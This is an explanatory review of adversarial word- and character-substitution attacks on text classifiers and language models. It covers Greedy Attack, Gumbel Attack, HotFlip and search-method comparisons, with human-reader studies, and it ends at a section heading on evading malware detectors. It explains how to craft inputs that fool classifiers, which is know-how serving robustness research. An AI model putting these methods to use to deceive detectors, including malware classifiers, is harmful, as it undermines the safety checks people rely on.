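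Training takes little computation compared with running Greedy Attack on many texts. In the 2018 preprint, Yang and colleagues trained on each data set for two epochs, or passes through the training texts. For two networks and 25,000 film reviews, with one draw of noise per text, this takes 100,000 model evaluations and as many gradient computations. With so few training texts, the noise made the relaxed objective too erratic to use alone for the film-review perturber, so they first trained it on Greedy Attack's replacement scores for 1,000 reviews. With two changes and 500 candidates, computing these scores takes another million evaluations. The total of 1.1 million is what Greedy Attack would need for about 790 reviews.

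### Mixtures that match no word

During training, the attacked model receives mixtures of word embeddings that match no real word, and a mixture can fool the model even if none of the words in it would. Suppose two candidate words have the single numbers 2 and −2 as embeddings, and the classifier computes z = |e| − 1 from the embedding e and answers "positive" if z is above zero. Both words give z = 1, so either one would leave the answer "positive". An equal mixture has e = 0 and z = −1, which changes the answer to "negative".

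A network trained on plain weighted averages would learn to produce that mixture, because it succeeds every time. Gumbel noise makes it succeed much less often, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the perturber gives each word a probability of 50%, the draws range from almost all of one word to almost all of the other, and the classifier errs only when both weights are between 0.25 and 0.75. This happens in 27% of draws at τ = 0.5, the temperature Yang and colleagues chose, and in 5% at τ = 0.1.

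Maddison and colleagues call the resulting loss of performance an integrality gap. They prove that with n values, the distribution has no peak at a mixture as long as τ is at most 1/(n − 1). For 500 candidates the limit is about 0.002, and a temperature that low would make the gradients very erratic. They describe the rule as conservative, and the best single temperature in their tests with two, four and eight values was 2/3. A temperature of 0.5 is close to that, but choosing among hundreds of positions or words involves far more values than they tested.

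A variant that Jang and colleagues call straight-through would keep mixtures out of the attacked model. The model receives only the value with the largest weight, and only the gradient computation uses the mixture, so the gradient doesn't match what the model received. In all four of their comparisons, on tasks with images of handwritten digits, this variant ended with a higher loss than the ordinary one. Those tasks are very different from attacks on text, so it could still be the better choice here.

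### Draws that coincide

The k positions are chosen independently, so the same word can be chosen more than once. With p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), two draws coincide 54% of the time, and the attacker then masks one position instead of two. Even if the identifier puts all its probability on the right k positions, the best it can do is give each a probability of 1/k. The chance that k draws cover all of them is then k!/kᵏ, which is 50% for two positions, 4% for five and 0.04% for ten. With five positions, the draws cover 3.4 of them on average.

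At attack time, however, the attacker changes the top k positions, which are all distinct. The identifier has therefore trained mostly on changes to fewer than k positions. If masking the best position is usually enough to change the prediction, training does little to make the identifier rank the other positions correctly, and its second choice may be poor. The perturber partly compensates because it trains on the actual top k positions, but it can't swap a badly chosen position for a better one.

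The Gumbel-top-k trick extends the Gumbel-max trick so that no item is drawn twice. The attacker adds noise to the log-probabilities once and takes the k largest scores instead of only the largest. This is equivalent to drawing k items one at a time without replacement. The table compares the two ways of drawing for k = 2.

| Positions masked | Two independent draws | Gumbel-top-2 |
|---|---|---|
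| 1 only | 49% | 0% |
| 2 only | 4% | 0% |
| 3 only | 1% | 0% |
| 1 and 2 | 28% | 64% |
| 1 and 3 | 14% | 31% |
| 2 and 3 | 4% | 5% |

Taking the k largest scores also has a smooth version. The attacker computes the softmax weights yᵢ, adds log(1 − yᵢ) to each position's noisy score to lower the scores of positions already chosen, and computes the softmax again. After k rounds, they add up the weights. With the noise from the first table and τ = 0.5, two rounds give (0.42, 0.57, 0.01) and (0.54, 0.41, 0.05), for a total of (0.96, 0.98, 0.06). These totals always sum to k, and here they come close to masking two whole words. By comparison, the maximum of two separate draws gave (0.97, 0.57, 0.01).

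*Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (2019) presents a relaxed method for choosing subsets as a drop-in replacement for existing methods, and reports improved performance. The method would suit the identifier well, because training would then rank positions in nearly the same way as the attack does. Yang and colleagues still use the maximum of independent draws in their 2020 version.

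### A budget fixed in advance

The training objective includes the number of draws, k, so the attacker must choose it before training. Greedy Attack can change one feature at a time until the prediction changes, but Gumbel Attack makes k changes to every text, even if one would have been enough. Comparing attacks that change one to five words requires training five pairs of networks. Because k is fixed, Yang and colleagues left Gumbel Attack out of a test with human readers in which each method kept changing words until it succeeded. They suggest letting the perturber learn how many features to change, or combining the two attacks.

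The objective also doesn't account for meaning. Even in the journal version, Gumbel Attack chooses replacements from the 500 most frequent words, without Greedy Attack's limit on embedding distance. That list includes "worst", which replaces "subtle" in one of the preprint's examples of Greedy Attack. If "worst" lowers the probability of "positive" more than any other word, training favors using it wherever possible, and the resulting review may really be negative. Limiting each position to near-synonyms would reduce this problem but leave the perturber fewer damaging words to choose from.

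### The same device in Learning to Explain

The identifier closely resembles the network in *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018), which explains a classifier's prediction by picking the k words of a text that reveal most about it. Jianbo Chen and Michael Jordan worked on both papers. That network has the same local and global paths, and it also takes the maximum of k independent relaxed choices, at a temperature of 0.1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this selects at most k features, because a feature drawn more than once counts only once.

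*Learning to Explain* uses the weights to keep the chosen words and set the rest to zero, while Gumbel Attack uses them to mask the chosen words and keep the rest. When Chen and colleagues kept ten words of each film review, the classifier gave the same answer as for the full text in about 91% of cases. But removing words that are enough to produce an answer does not always change it. If a review contains "wonderful" three times, keeping one may be enough for the classifier to answer "positive", but masking one leaves two others. An attacker therefore has to train the identifier for the attack rather than take the words from an explanation.

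Another difference is that Chen and colleagues pass gradients through a second network instead of the classifier they want to explain. They train this network to predict the classifier's output from the selected words alone. They need only the classifier's output probabilities for the training texts, so the method works on models whose internals are hidden.

### Can the attacker treat the model as a black box?

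In the journal version's comparison of methods, Yang and colleagues mark Gumbel Attack as applicable to black-box models. Their own training procedure needs much more than the model's outputs, and they state that they assume the model is differentiable. By the chain rule, the slope of the objective with respect to the perturber's weights is

(slope of log f with respect to the embeddings) × (slope of the embeddings with respect to θ)

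The second factor comes from the attacker's own network, but the first requires a gradient through the attacked model. The attacker must also feed mixtures of embeddings into the model, which is impossible through an interface that accepts only text. Training is therefore white-box. The attack phase needs no access to the model because it doesn't use it.

The 2018 preprint has "Yes / No" in the same place and explains how black-box training would work. There, Yang and colleagues give each network an objective with two parts, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂. The first part is the relaxed objective above. The second rewards the network for giving high probability to the choices that Greedy Attack scores highly, on a subset D₀ of the training texts. For the perturber, the second part is

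(λ₂/|D₀|) Σₓ Σᵢ log Σⱼ q_θ(x)ᵢⱼ · f(x(i→wⱼ))

where x runs over the texts in D₀, i over the selected positions and j over the candidates. The scores f(x(i→wⱼ)) come from ordinary evaluations of real texts, and they stay constant while the network trains. Setting λ₁ to 0 removes the relaxed part, and with it the need for gradients through the attacked model. The perturber then learns to predict the results of a greedy search.

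Like Greedy Attack, this version scores one change at a time, so the networks no longer learn from combinations of changes. The matching objective for the identifier contains 1 − f(x(i)), the same apparent sign error as in the preprint's derivation of Greedy Attack. Even with the sign corrected, the objective does not rank positions after the first, which is the other flaw in that derivation. Yang and colleagues say this version needs d + |W′|ᵏ evaluations per training text, which would be about 250,000 for two changes. The scores actually require only 1,400, as in Greedy Attack, so a subset of 1,000 reviews would need 1.4 million evaluations.

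None of the preprint's results come from this version. Every network was trained on the relaxed objective, and the film-review perturber used greedy scores only for its head start. The journal version leaves λ₁, λ₂ and the greedy part out of its final objectives, although one sentence still describes the method as combined with the greedy approximation "on a small subset of the training data".

An attacker without gradients can instead train the two networks against a substitute model, like the one Papernot and colleagues trained in earlier work or the stand-in used in *Learning to Explain*. The attack then depends on transfer, meaning that changes that fool the substitute must also fool the original model, which Yang and colleagues test separately. The other option is REINFORCE, an older training method that makes real choices, observes the outcome, and raises the probability of choices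 that turned out well. It needs only the model's outputs, but Jang and colleagues say its gradient estimates are highly variable, which makes training slow. Yang and colleagues chose the Gumbel trick over REINFORCE, reporting that it performed better and had lower variance in their experiments.

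## How the two attacks did on three text classifiers

Yang and colleagues tested both attacks on three text classifiers. Greedy Attack changed more predictions than any other method on all three, and Gumbel Attack took the least time per text. The reason Greedy Attack did better is less clear, as is how many of the altered texts kept their meaning.

### The classifiers and the rival methods

The classifiers sort film reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDB), questions from Yahoo! Answers, and news items from the AG's News collection.

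| Data set | Classes | Classifier | Test texts | Correct on unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | word-based CNN | 25,000 | 90.1% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 10 | word-based LSTM | 60,000 | 70.84% |
| AG's News | 4 | character-based CNN | 7,600 | 90.09% |

A convolutional neural network (CNN) uses convolutional layers like those in Gumbel Attack's own networks. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a text word by word, updating a memory after each one. Both were standard designs in 2018 but no longer are. The film-review CNN has about 350,000 weights, while even small language models today have billions.

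The five rival methods differ in how they choose positions and in what they put there:

- Delete-1 Score masks the k words that Greedy Attack would replace.
- Saliency ranks words by the size of the gradient with respect to their embeddings, and also masks the top k.
- Saliency-FGSM picks the same words as Saliency but replaces them, using the sign-matching rule of Projected FGSM.
- Projected FGSM applies that rule to randomly chosen words.
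- DeepWordBug, which Gao and colleagues published in 2018, gives each word one score based on the text before it and another based on the text after it. It adds the two, using weights that the user sets, and alters characters in the highest-scoring words.

Yang and colleagues report each result as an "accuracy", which is how often the model gives an altered text the same answer as the original, whether or not that answer is correct. Every model therefore starts at 100%, including the Yahoo! classifier, which gets 29% of the unaltered questions wrong. An attack's success rate is 1 minus this accuracy.

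### Success rates

In the 2018 preprint, Greedy Attack changed the prediction for 75% of film reviews by replacing two words in each, and Gumbel Attack did so for 25%. Yang and colleagues gave both attacks the same 500 replacement words, so the candidate set doesn't explain the gap. In the journal version, Greedy Attack still did better despite its stricter candidate set.

On the news items, Greedy Attack reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing, 25% for four classes, by changing only five characters per item. That is less than 2% of the average item, which has about 279 characters. (The journal article gives 278.6 as the number of words, but the printed items have only a few dozen words each.) Gumbel Attack changed ten characters per item and lowered accuracy by only 46%.

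Comparing this accuracy with guessing can mislead, because an attack that always succeeded would bring it down to 0. The 25% is the share of predictions that stayed the same, which may differ from the share of correct answers. The classifier got about 10% of the unaltered items wrong, and an attack can turn some of those answers into right ones, so the share of correct answers could be anywhere from about 15% to 35%.

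Gumbel Attack did well on the film reviews. On the Yahoo! questions it did worse than Saliency-FGSM, which needs no training, and on the news items it did worse than Delete-1 Score.

Delete-1 Score is the most informative comparison for Greedy Attack, because the two differ only in what they put in the chosen positions. In one test on film reviews, each method kept changing words until the classifier's prediction changed. Greedy Attack needed 2.1 words on average and Delete-1 Score needed 18.2, so most of Greedy Attack's advantage comes from the replacement stage. Delete-1 Score masks words, which only removes evidence for the current class, while a replacement can also add evidence for another class. This difference may matter less for characters, because masking one letter already spoils a word. That could be why Delete-1 Score came second on the news items.

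Saliency-FGSM, which also replaces words, needed 9.2 replacements. It chooses each replacement using the gradient at the original word, while Greedy Attack runs the model on every candidate. Yang and colleagues did not test Greedy Attack's replacements at randomly chosen positions, which would have shown how much the masking stage contributes.

### Speed

Yang and colleagues timed every method on a single Nvidia Tesla K80 GPU. Gumbel Attack was the fastest per text, even when they included its training time, divided among all the texts in the test set.

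Gumbel Attack's speed advantage depends on having many texts to attack. The test sets contain between 7,600 and 60,000 texts. With only a handful of texts, Greedy Attack would finish long before Gumbel Attack had trained its networks.

### Transfer to other models

To test transfer, Yang and colleagues trained new models and gave them the texts they had altered to fool the original ones. For the film reviews, the new models were an LSTM and a CNN with extra layers. For the Yahoo! questions, they were a CNN and a one-directional LSTM that starts from GloVe embeddings.

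Gumbel Attack's changes worked about as well on the new models as on the original ones, for both data sets. Greedy Attack's changes still worked on the new models for the Yahoo! questions but lost some of their effect for the film reviews.

Gumbel Attack's changes also work on other models, probably because any classifier trained on the Yahoo! questions learns to link the replacement words strongly to particular classes. The journal article prints 15 of these questions as altered by the attack, and in each one the attack replaces two words with the same word. It uses only five replacement words: "bush" in seven questions, "cup" in four, "jesus" in two, and "windows" and "song" in one each. "Bush" moves a question to Politics and Government, and "cup" moves it to Sports.

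In the film reviews, by contrast, Greedy Attack sometimes found a mistake that another model would have no particular reason to make. It replaced "loved" with "beloved" in two reviews, and both predictions changed from positive to negative.

If the 15 questions are typical, an attacker may not need a trained perturber for this data set, because a list with one strong word for each class would supply the same replacements. Yang and colleagues did not compare Gumbel Attack with such a list.

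They also don't specify which prediction they compare the new models' answers with. If it is the original model's prediction, some of the apparent success may not come from the attack, because two classifiers that are each right about 70% of the time can disagree on many unaltered questions.

### Human readers

Yang and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check whether the altered texts kept their correct labels. They took a random sample of film reviews that the classifier got right and used four methods to change words until the classifier's answer changed. Five workers then judged each review to be positive, negative or neutral. A review counted as misleading if most of them chose the wrong label or "neutral", or if no answer had a majority.

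| Method | Words changed on average | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original reviews) | 0 | 89.0% |
| Greedy Attack | 2.12 | 84.4% |
| DeepWordBug | 25.82 | 81.6% |
| Saliency-FGSM | 9.20 | 80.7% |
| Delete-1 Score | 18.16 | 77.1% |

Yang and colleagues attribute Greedy Attack's result to its small number of changes. But DeepWordBug changed the most words and still misled readers less than Saliency-FGSM or Delete-1 Score did, so the kind of change probably matters too. Readers can often work out a misspelled word but have to guess at a missing one. The differences are also small. The article doesn't give the number of reviews in this test, but with 200, as in the second test, each percentage would have a standard error of two to three points.

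Gumbel Attack makes a fixed number of changes, so it was tested separately, with two words changed per film review and ten characters per news item. For each data set, the workers saw 200 texts on which the attack had changed the classifier's answer. Their accuracy fell from 83.3% to 75.8% on the reviews and from 93.3% to 91.2% on the news items. On these texts, the attack misled people far less often than it misled the classifiers.

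The preprint describes a different test, which used three workers per text and, from each data set, 200 texts that both attacks had altered successfully. Yang and colleagues left out the Yahoo! questions because there were many classes and some questions fitted more than one. On the film reviews, human accuracy fell by 10.5 points for Greedy Attack and 7.5 points for Gumbel Attack.

Greedy Attack's loss in the journal version is only 4.6 points. In the preprint, it chose replacements from the 500 frequent words and repeatedly replaced words such as "wonderful" and "fantastic" with "worst". The journal version's stricter candidate set probably helped, although the reviews, the number of workers and the stopping rule also changed between the two tests.

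### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

Readers can still recognise the right label when a replacement reverses the meaning of a sentence. In one negative film review, Gumbel Attack changed "just disappointed" to "just excellent". In another review, it replaced "not" with "amazing" in the phrase "I was not impressed". The film reviews average 326 words, and the rest of the review usually makes the verdict clear. In a one-sentence review, either change could reverse the correct label.

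Greedy Attack's limit on embedding distance was also loose enough to allow replacements with very different meanings. In a film review, "unconvincing" replaced "fantastic", and on the Yahoo! questions, the attack replaced "band" with "cup", "jacks" with "bush" and "bored" with "diet". The size of the Yahoo! classifier implies a dictionary of about 20,000 words, so Chen's 5% rule leaves an average of about 1,000 candidates per word, most of which can't be synonyms.

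Other attacks from the same period had similar problems. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two of them in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. TextFooler ranks a text's words by importance and replaces them greedily, much like Greedy Attack. GeneticAttack uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly combines and modifies the best ones. Both attacks are supposed to replace words only with synonyms.

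Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether each altered text preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark, but TextFooler scored 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. An automatic grammar checker found that 38% of the changes introduced errors.

They then tightened TextFooler's rules until people agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same, and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. On three sets of reviews, the attack's success rate against BERT, a language model from 2018, fell from 85–93% to 5–14%. Most of the fall came from requiring each replacement to have an embedding very close to the original word's. With only that rule removed, the success rate was 53–87%.

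The choice of candidates can therefore matter much more than the search method. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same rules, the genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often than the greedy search (95% against 91% under the loose rules, 12% against 11% under the strict ones) but needed over 40 times as many queries. They argue that researchers should never change the search method and the rules at the same time, because nobody can then tell which change made the difference. The comparison of Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack in the journal version has this flaw on the two word-based data sets, but the one in the preprint does not.

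In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) found that four common ways of choosing replacement words each produced a large share of words that were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. Filters based on the similarity of word or sentence embeddings did not reliably catch them. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), even substitutions made by people increased the number of grammatical errors in 34.7% of texts.

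The largest test with human readers suggests that word-substitution attacks typically reduce readers' accuracy more than they did in Yang and colleagues' tests. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people reviews altered by one of nine attacks. The participants correctly labeled 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the originals. For individual attacks, the figure ranged from 55.4%, close to guessing, to 87.5%. They also suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the altered texts, compared with 21% of the originals.

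These reviews had at most 50 words, so each replacement changed a larger share of the text than in Yang and colleagues' tests. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that texts with more changed words looked more suspicious, but the number of changes did not affect how often people chose the correct label. This is another reason to doubt that changing few words explains why Greedy Attack misled few readers.

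Some estimates are much worse. According to *Breaking BERT* (2025), Hauser and colleagues found in 2021 that 96% to 99% of the word-substitution attacks they studied on BERT did not preserve meaning. Both sets of figures can be right, because a text can keep its label even when its meaning changes.

### Current language models

Much of the research has moved from small classifiers to large language models, which can classify a text from written instructions without being trained for the task. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) presents an attack on such classifiers. Word substitution is still used against them. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) includes in its comparison a method that asks the language model itself to replace words with synonyms, and tries up to twenty times to find a version that the model gets wrong. *Position* (2025), an essay on the field, argues that progress has become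 harder to measure because the older work had simple models and clear goals, such as changing a label.

Language models still make more mistakes when a text contains misspellings. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, introduced a typing error into 10% of the words in four sets of questions. When they replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on, accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%.

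They attribute this to how language models read text. A model splits its input into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and a typing error breaks a familiar word into unusual pieces. Adding fillers such as "um" lengthens a text without breaking any words, and it had almost no effect on accuracy.

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the losses were largest on mathematical problems, where a single misread number can make the answer wrong. On the task most like text classification, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, keyboard errors lowered the scores of four smaller models by 7 to 12 points. Changing five characters in a news item can affect a similar share of the words, but it changed about 75% of the character-based CNN's predictions. However, Greedy Attack searched for damaging changes, while Zhu and colleagues made theirs at random. A search could do much more damage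 to a language model than random errors do, but their experiment did not measure how much.

Some models can cope with much more heavily altered text. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted an invisible character after every visible one in mathematical problems. DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 88.5% of the altered problems, compared with 94.4% of the originals. The smaller Qwen3-30B fell from 95.6% to 57.5%. With three invisible characters after each visible one, DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 70.6% and Qwen3-30B solved 2.2%.

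## When greedy search comes close to the best attack

Greedy search can miss the best attack, but Lei and colleagues describe a condition under which it cannot miss by much. They treat an attack as a choice of positions. For a set S of positions, f(S) is the highest output the attacker can get for a chosen wrong class by changing only the words in S:

f(S) = max C(a) over all permitted texts a that differ from x only at positions in S

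Here C is the classifier's output for that class. The attacker wants the set of at most k positions with the highest f(S).

### Diminishing returns

A set function is monotone if adding positions never lowers it. The function f is always monotone, because the attacker may leave any word in S as it was. It is submodular if the gain from a position never grows as the set grows. Whenever T contains every position in S, and i is a position outside T,

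f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T)

Greedy search starts with the empty set. At each step it computes f for every set formed by adding one position to the current set, and keeps the set with the highest value. If the current set's value is g below that of the best set of k positions, adding all k of those positions would close the gap. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of them alone must sum to at least g. At least one of them therefore gains g/k or more, and the greedy step gains at least as much.

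Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap, and k steps leave at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ. This fraction never exceeds 1/e, so greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain with any number of changes. It achieves at least 75% with two changes and 67% with five.

The bound applies to the gain in the classifier's output, not to the success rate. If the best attack raises the wrong class's probability from 0 to 0.7, the bound guarantees only that greedy search raises it to about 0.44. With two classes, an attack needs to push that probability above 0.5, so greedy search could fail on a text where the best attack succeeds.

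### Why ranking once is not enough

Greedy Attack scores each position once and keeps the k highest-scoring positions, so the guarantee does not cover it. For example, in a CNN that keeps only the highest value of each filter, changing word 1 or word 2 could raise the same filter's value by 0.5, while changing word 3 could raise another filter's value by 0.3.

| Positions changed | f |
|---|---|
| 1 alone, or 2 alone | 0.5 |
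| 3 alone | 0.3 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 0.8 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.8 |

With k = 2, an attacker who ranks the positions once picks words 1 and 2 and gets 0.5. An attacker who rescores after each step picks word 1, finds that word 2 now adds nothing, and picks word 3 instead, which gives 0.8, the best possible value.

A larger budget k can make this worse. Suppose five words all raise the same filter by 0.5, and five others each raise a different filter by 0.49. With k = 5, ranking the words once and taking the top five gains 0.5, while the best choice gains 2.46. For a submodular f, ranking once guarantees only 1/k of the best gain, and the top position alone achieves that much. Greedy Attack doesn't have this guarantee because it ranks positions by masking them.

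Rescoring does not help when two words matter only together. Let f(1) = f(2) = 0 and f(1,2) = 0.9, and let word 3 add 0.1 to any set. With k = 2, both methods pick word 3 first. Adding either word 1 or word 2 then gains nothing, so both methods end at 0.1 and miss the pair worth 0.9. This f is not submodular, because word 2 adds nothing by itself but adds 0.9 after word 1.

### Which networks have diminishing returns

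Lei and colleagues present proofs of submodularity for two simplified networks. The first is a word-based CNN, under these assumptions:

- The output is a weighted sum of each filter's highest value, with no negative weights and no softmax.
- The network has no dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.
- The windows of words that the filters read do not overlap.
- Every permitted replacement raises each filter's response or leaves it unchanged.

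The second is a recurrent network (the family that includes LSTMs) whose memory is a single number. The weights on that memory must be positive, and the function that updates it must be non-decreasing and concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly. The LSTM in the paper's experiments has 512 memory units.

The CNN theorem does not hold as broadly as stated. Its proof handles one-word windows and then treats each longer window as a single feature, but the attacker changes individual words. Suppose a filter reads two words and outputs max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1), and replacing either word raises its u from 0 to 1. This filter meets every assumption of the theorem, but replacing one word leaves the output at 0, while replacing both raises it to 1.

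The theorem can also fail with one-word windows if a word has several candidates. Suppose filters A, B and C start at 0. One candidate for word 1 raises A and B to 1, and another raises C to 1. Word 2 can raise only A, and word 3 only B. Changing word 3 as well as word 1 gains nothing, since f stays at 2. But if the attacker already changes words 1 and 2, adding word 3 raises f from 2 to 3, because the attacker can now use word 1 for C. The gain from word 3 is therefore larger when more words are changed. The proof holds for one-word windows with one candidate per word.

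The greedy search in the theorem computes f(S) exactly, which means trying every combination of replacements in S. Practical greedy searches usually keep the replacements they have already made, so in this example they would use word 1 for A and B and never get past 2.

### A search guided by gradients

Lei and colleagues' word search changes several words at once. In each round, the attacker computes the gradient with respect to every word's embedding, selects the five words with the largest gradients, tries all combinations of candidates for them, and keeps the best text. This can find pairs of changes that work only together, provided that both words are among the five. It can also require a lot of computation, since 15 candidates per word, the maximum allowed, would give 16⁵ combinations, or about a million.

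Lei and colleagues compared this search with two earlier methods on a CNN, using the same candidates. Kuleshov and colleagues' greedy search makes the best single replacement at each step, while Gong and colleagues' method relies on gradients alone. The table gives the success rates when each method could replace up to 20% of the words.

| Task | Greedy search | Gradients alone | Gradient-guided search |
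|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-news detection | 28.4% | 12.8% | 45.4% |
| Spam filtering | 24.9% | 3.4% | 45.3% |
| Yelp review sentiment | 45.0% | 9.1% | 55.9% |

The gradient-guided search took about a quarter of the time of the greedy search. But the comparison disadvantaged the greedy search, because the CNN kept 5% dropout on during the attack, which made its output vary at random. Lei and colleagues note that this noise could hide the gain from a single replacement, while five replacements make a larger difference.

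Their full attack paraphrases whole sentences before it replaces words. It lowered the CNN's accuracy from 93.1% to 35.4% on news, from 99.1% to 48.6% on spam and from 93.6% to 23.1% on Yelp reviews. The LSTM's accuracy fell to 16.5% on news, 31.1% on spam and 30.0% on Yelp reviews. The greedy search lowered accuracy less in five of these six cases, even though it could replace up to half the words. But it did not paraphrase sentences, so these results are weak evidence about which search is better.

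### Estimating a swap without running the model

Rescoring is expensive because each step tests every candidate at every position. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, replaced most of those tests with an estimate. If the attacker swaps value a for value b at some position, the loss changes by approximately

(e_b − e_a)·∇L

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. Ebrahimi and colleagues write the same quantity as a difference between two slopes of the one-hot vector.

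In the earlier example, "good" was at (1.0, 1.0), "piano" at (0.1, 0.9) and "bad" at (0.0, 0.0). If the gradient at "good" is (−0.4, −0.4), the estimate is 0.8 for "bad" and 0.4 for "piano". The attacker compares real words directly, so there is no need to choose a step size or map a shifted vector back to the nearest word.

One model evaluation and one gradient computation give the estimates for every possible swap in a text, which is about 19,000 swaps for a 279-character news item with a 69-character alphabet. However, the attack is white-box, so it needs access to the model's gradients.

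The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant between the old word and the new one. Suppose the loss actually changes by 0.4d − 0.15d², where d is the total fall in the two coordinates. "Piano" has d = 1 and raises the loss by 0.25, while "bad" has d = 2 and raises it by 0.20, but the estimate ranks "bad" higher. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that language models handle badly, therefore restricts its search to tokens near the current one.

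A single gradient also cannot show how changes at different positions interact. Lei and colleagues prove that if the attacker adds up such estimates, each position contributes a fixed amount, so ranking the positions once solves the approximate problem exactly. Those estimates would miss the redundancy between the two words in the example. Ebrahimi and colleagues recompute the gradient after each change, which reveals some of these interactions.

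Using beam search with ten partial solutions and changing at most 10% of the characters, the method made a character-based news classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the items. Greedy search did worse, especially at high confidence. On a word-based sentiment classifier, with strict rules to preserve meaning, the method could create only 41 adversarial examples with one or two word swaps, from 2% of the reviews the classifier got right.

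*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the estimate to choose word changes that make a model's written reasoning less useful for training another model.

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured how well the estimate predicts real gains. They searched for short texts that strongly activate chosen internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They used the estimate to shortlist 1,024 tokens, drew swaps from the shortlist at random, and ran the model on each. Higher-ranked swaps were hardly more likely to help, but the largest gains were concentrated near the top of the shortlist. The estimate also undervalued many useful swaps, particularly those to punctuation and formatting tokens.

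Cardoso and colleagues also repeated the search from the same starting texts. The final activations typically differed by 20% of the strongest activation found in ordinary text. This suggests that many runs stopped at a local optimum, a text that no single swap improves. These searches maximise an internal activation, so the figures may differ for attacks on classifiers.

### Greedy search against its rivals

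*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared search methods using the same candidates for each. The table shows two of its fifteen settings, both attacks on BERT. The candidates come from WordNet and HowNet, two databases of word meanings. Particle swarm search keeps a population of altered texts and moves them towards the best ones found so far. The query counts are averages over successful attacks, with no limit on the number of queries.

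| Search method | Yelp reviews, WordNet: success | Queries | Short film reviews, HowNet: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 53.9% | 118 | 48.8% | 49 |
| Rank once by masking | 55.3% | 232 | 53.6% | 58 |
| Greedy, rescoring each step | 63.2% | 1,480 | 78.6% | 214 |
| Beam search, 8 texts | 67.3% | 9,674 | 81.2% | 632 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 | 80.0% | 1,670 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 82.4% | 2,039 |

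Greedy Attack does something close to ranking positions once by masking. Rescoring, which tests every candidate at every position again, beat a single ranking in all fifteen settings, by 0.5 to 25 percentage points (median 3). Yoo and colleagues did not test recomputing only the masking scores, which would take less computation.

Beam search with eight texts scored 0.2 to 6.4 points higher than greedy search. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers such as BERT may be approximately submodular. The small gains from beam search fit that idea but are weak evidence for it, because beam search can also miss the best attack. On the Yelp reviews in the table, particle swarm search scored almost 12 points higher than greedy search.

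When every method had the same query limit, the best method depended on that limit. On both sets of reviews, ranking once did well with few queries, and greedy and beam search overtook it as the limit rose. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm search did worse. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking once for long texts or when time is short, and otherwise beam or particle swarm search.

An attacker can choose queries more carefully with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to predict the scores of untested texts, and queries those with the largest expected improvement. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, developed a version that learns during the search which positions matter and can change the same word more than once. They compared it with each competing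 attack using that attack's own candidate set and query budget. These are the results for BERT on AG's News.

| Rival method | Rival: success | Queries | Bayesian search: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS (greedy, ranks once) | 57.1% | 367 | 77.4% | 217 |
| TextFooler (greedy, ranks once) | 84.7% | 346 | 96.0% | 154 |
| Particle swarm | 67.2% | 65,860 | 70.8% | 5,176 |

Bayesian search had a smaller advantage where competing methods already succeeded almost every time. It succeeded on 99.6% of IMDB reviews and TextFooler on 99.1%, though Bayesian search needed fewer than half as many queries. On proteins, which are sequences of amino acids, Bayesian search succeeded 99.8% of the time against a network that predicts whether a protein is an enzyme, compared with 83.8% for TextFooler.

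All the greedy methods that Lee and colleagues tested rank the positions only once, so some of the 20-point lead over PWWS may come from abandoning a fixed ranking, which greedy search with rescoring also does. In *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, Bao, Han and colleagues (2022) say that rescoring takes a prohibitive amount of computation when an input has many features or many possible values. Their alternative uses gradients to shortlist features, then divides its trials between features that have worked well and those it has rarely tried. They report that it used between a tenth and a third as much computation as the methods they compared it with.

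## Malware: changing bytes without breaking the program

A program file can have millions of bytes, and many of them can't change without affecting what the program does. Yang and colleagues didn't test Greedy Attack or Gumbel Attack on malware, but other researchers have attacked malware detectors with related methods. Most of these methods follow gradients, and one uses Gumbel-softmax.

### What MalConv reads

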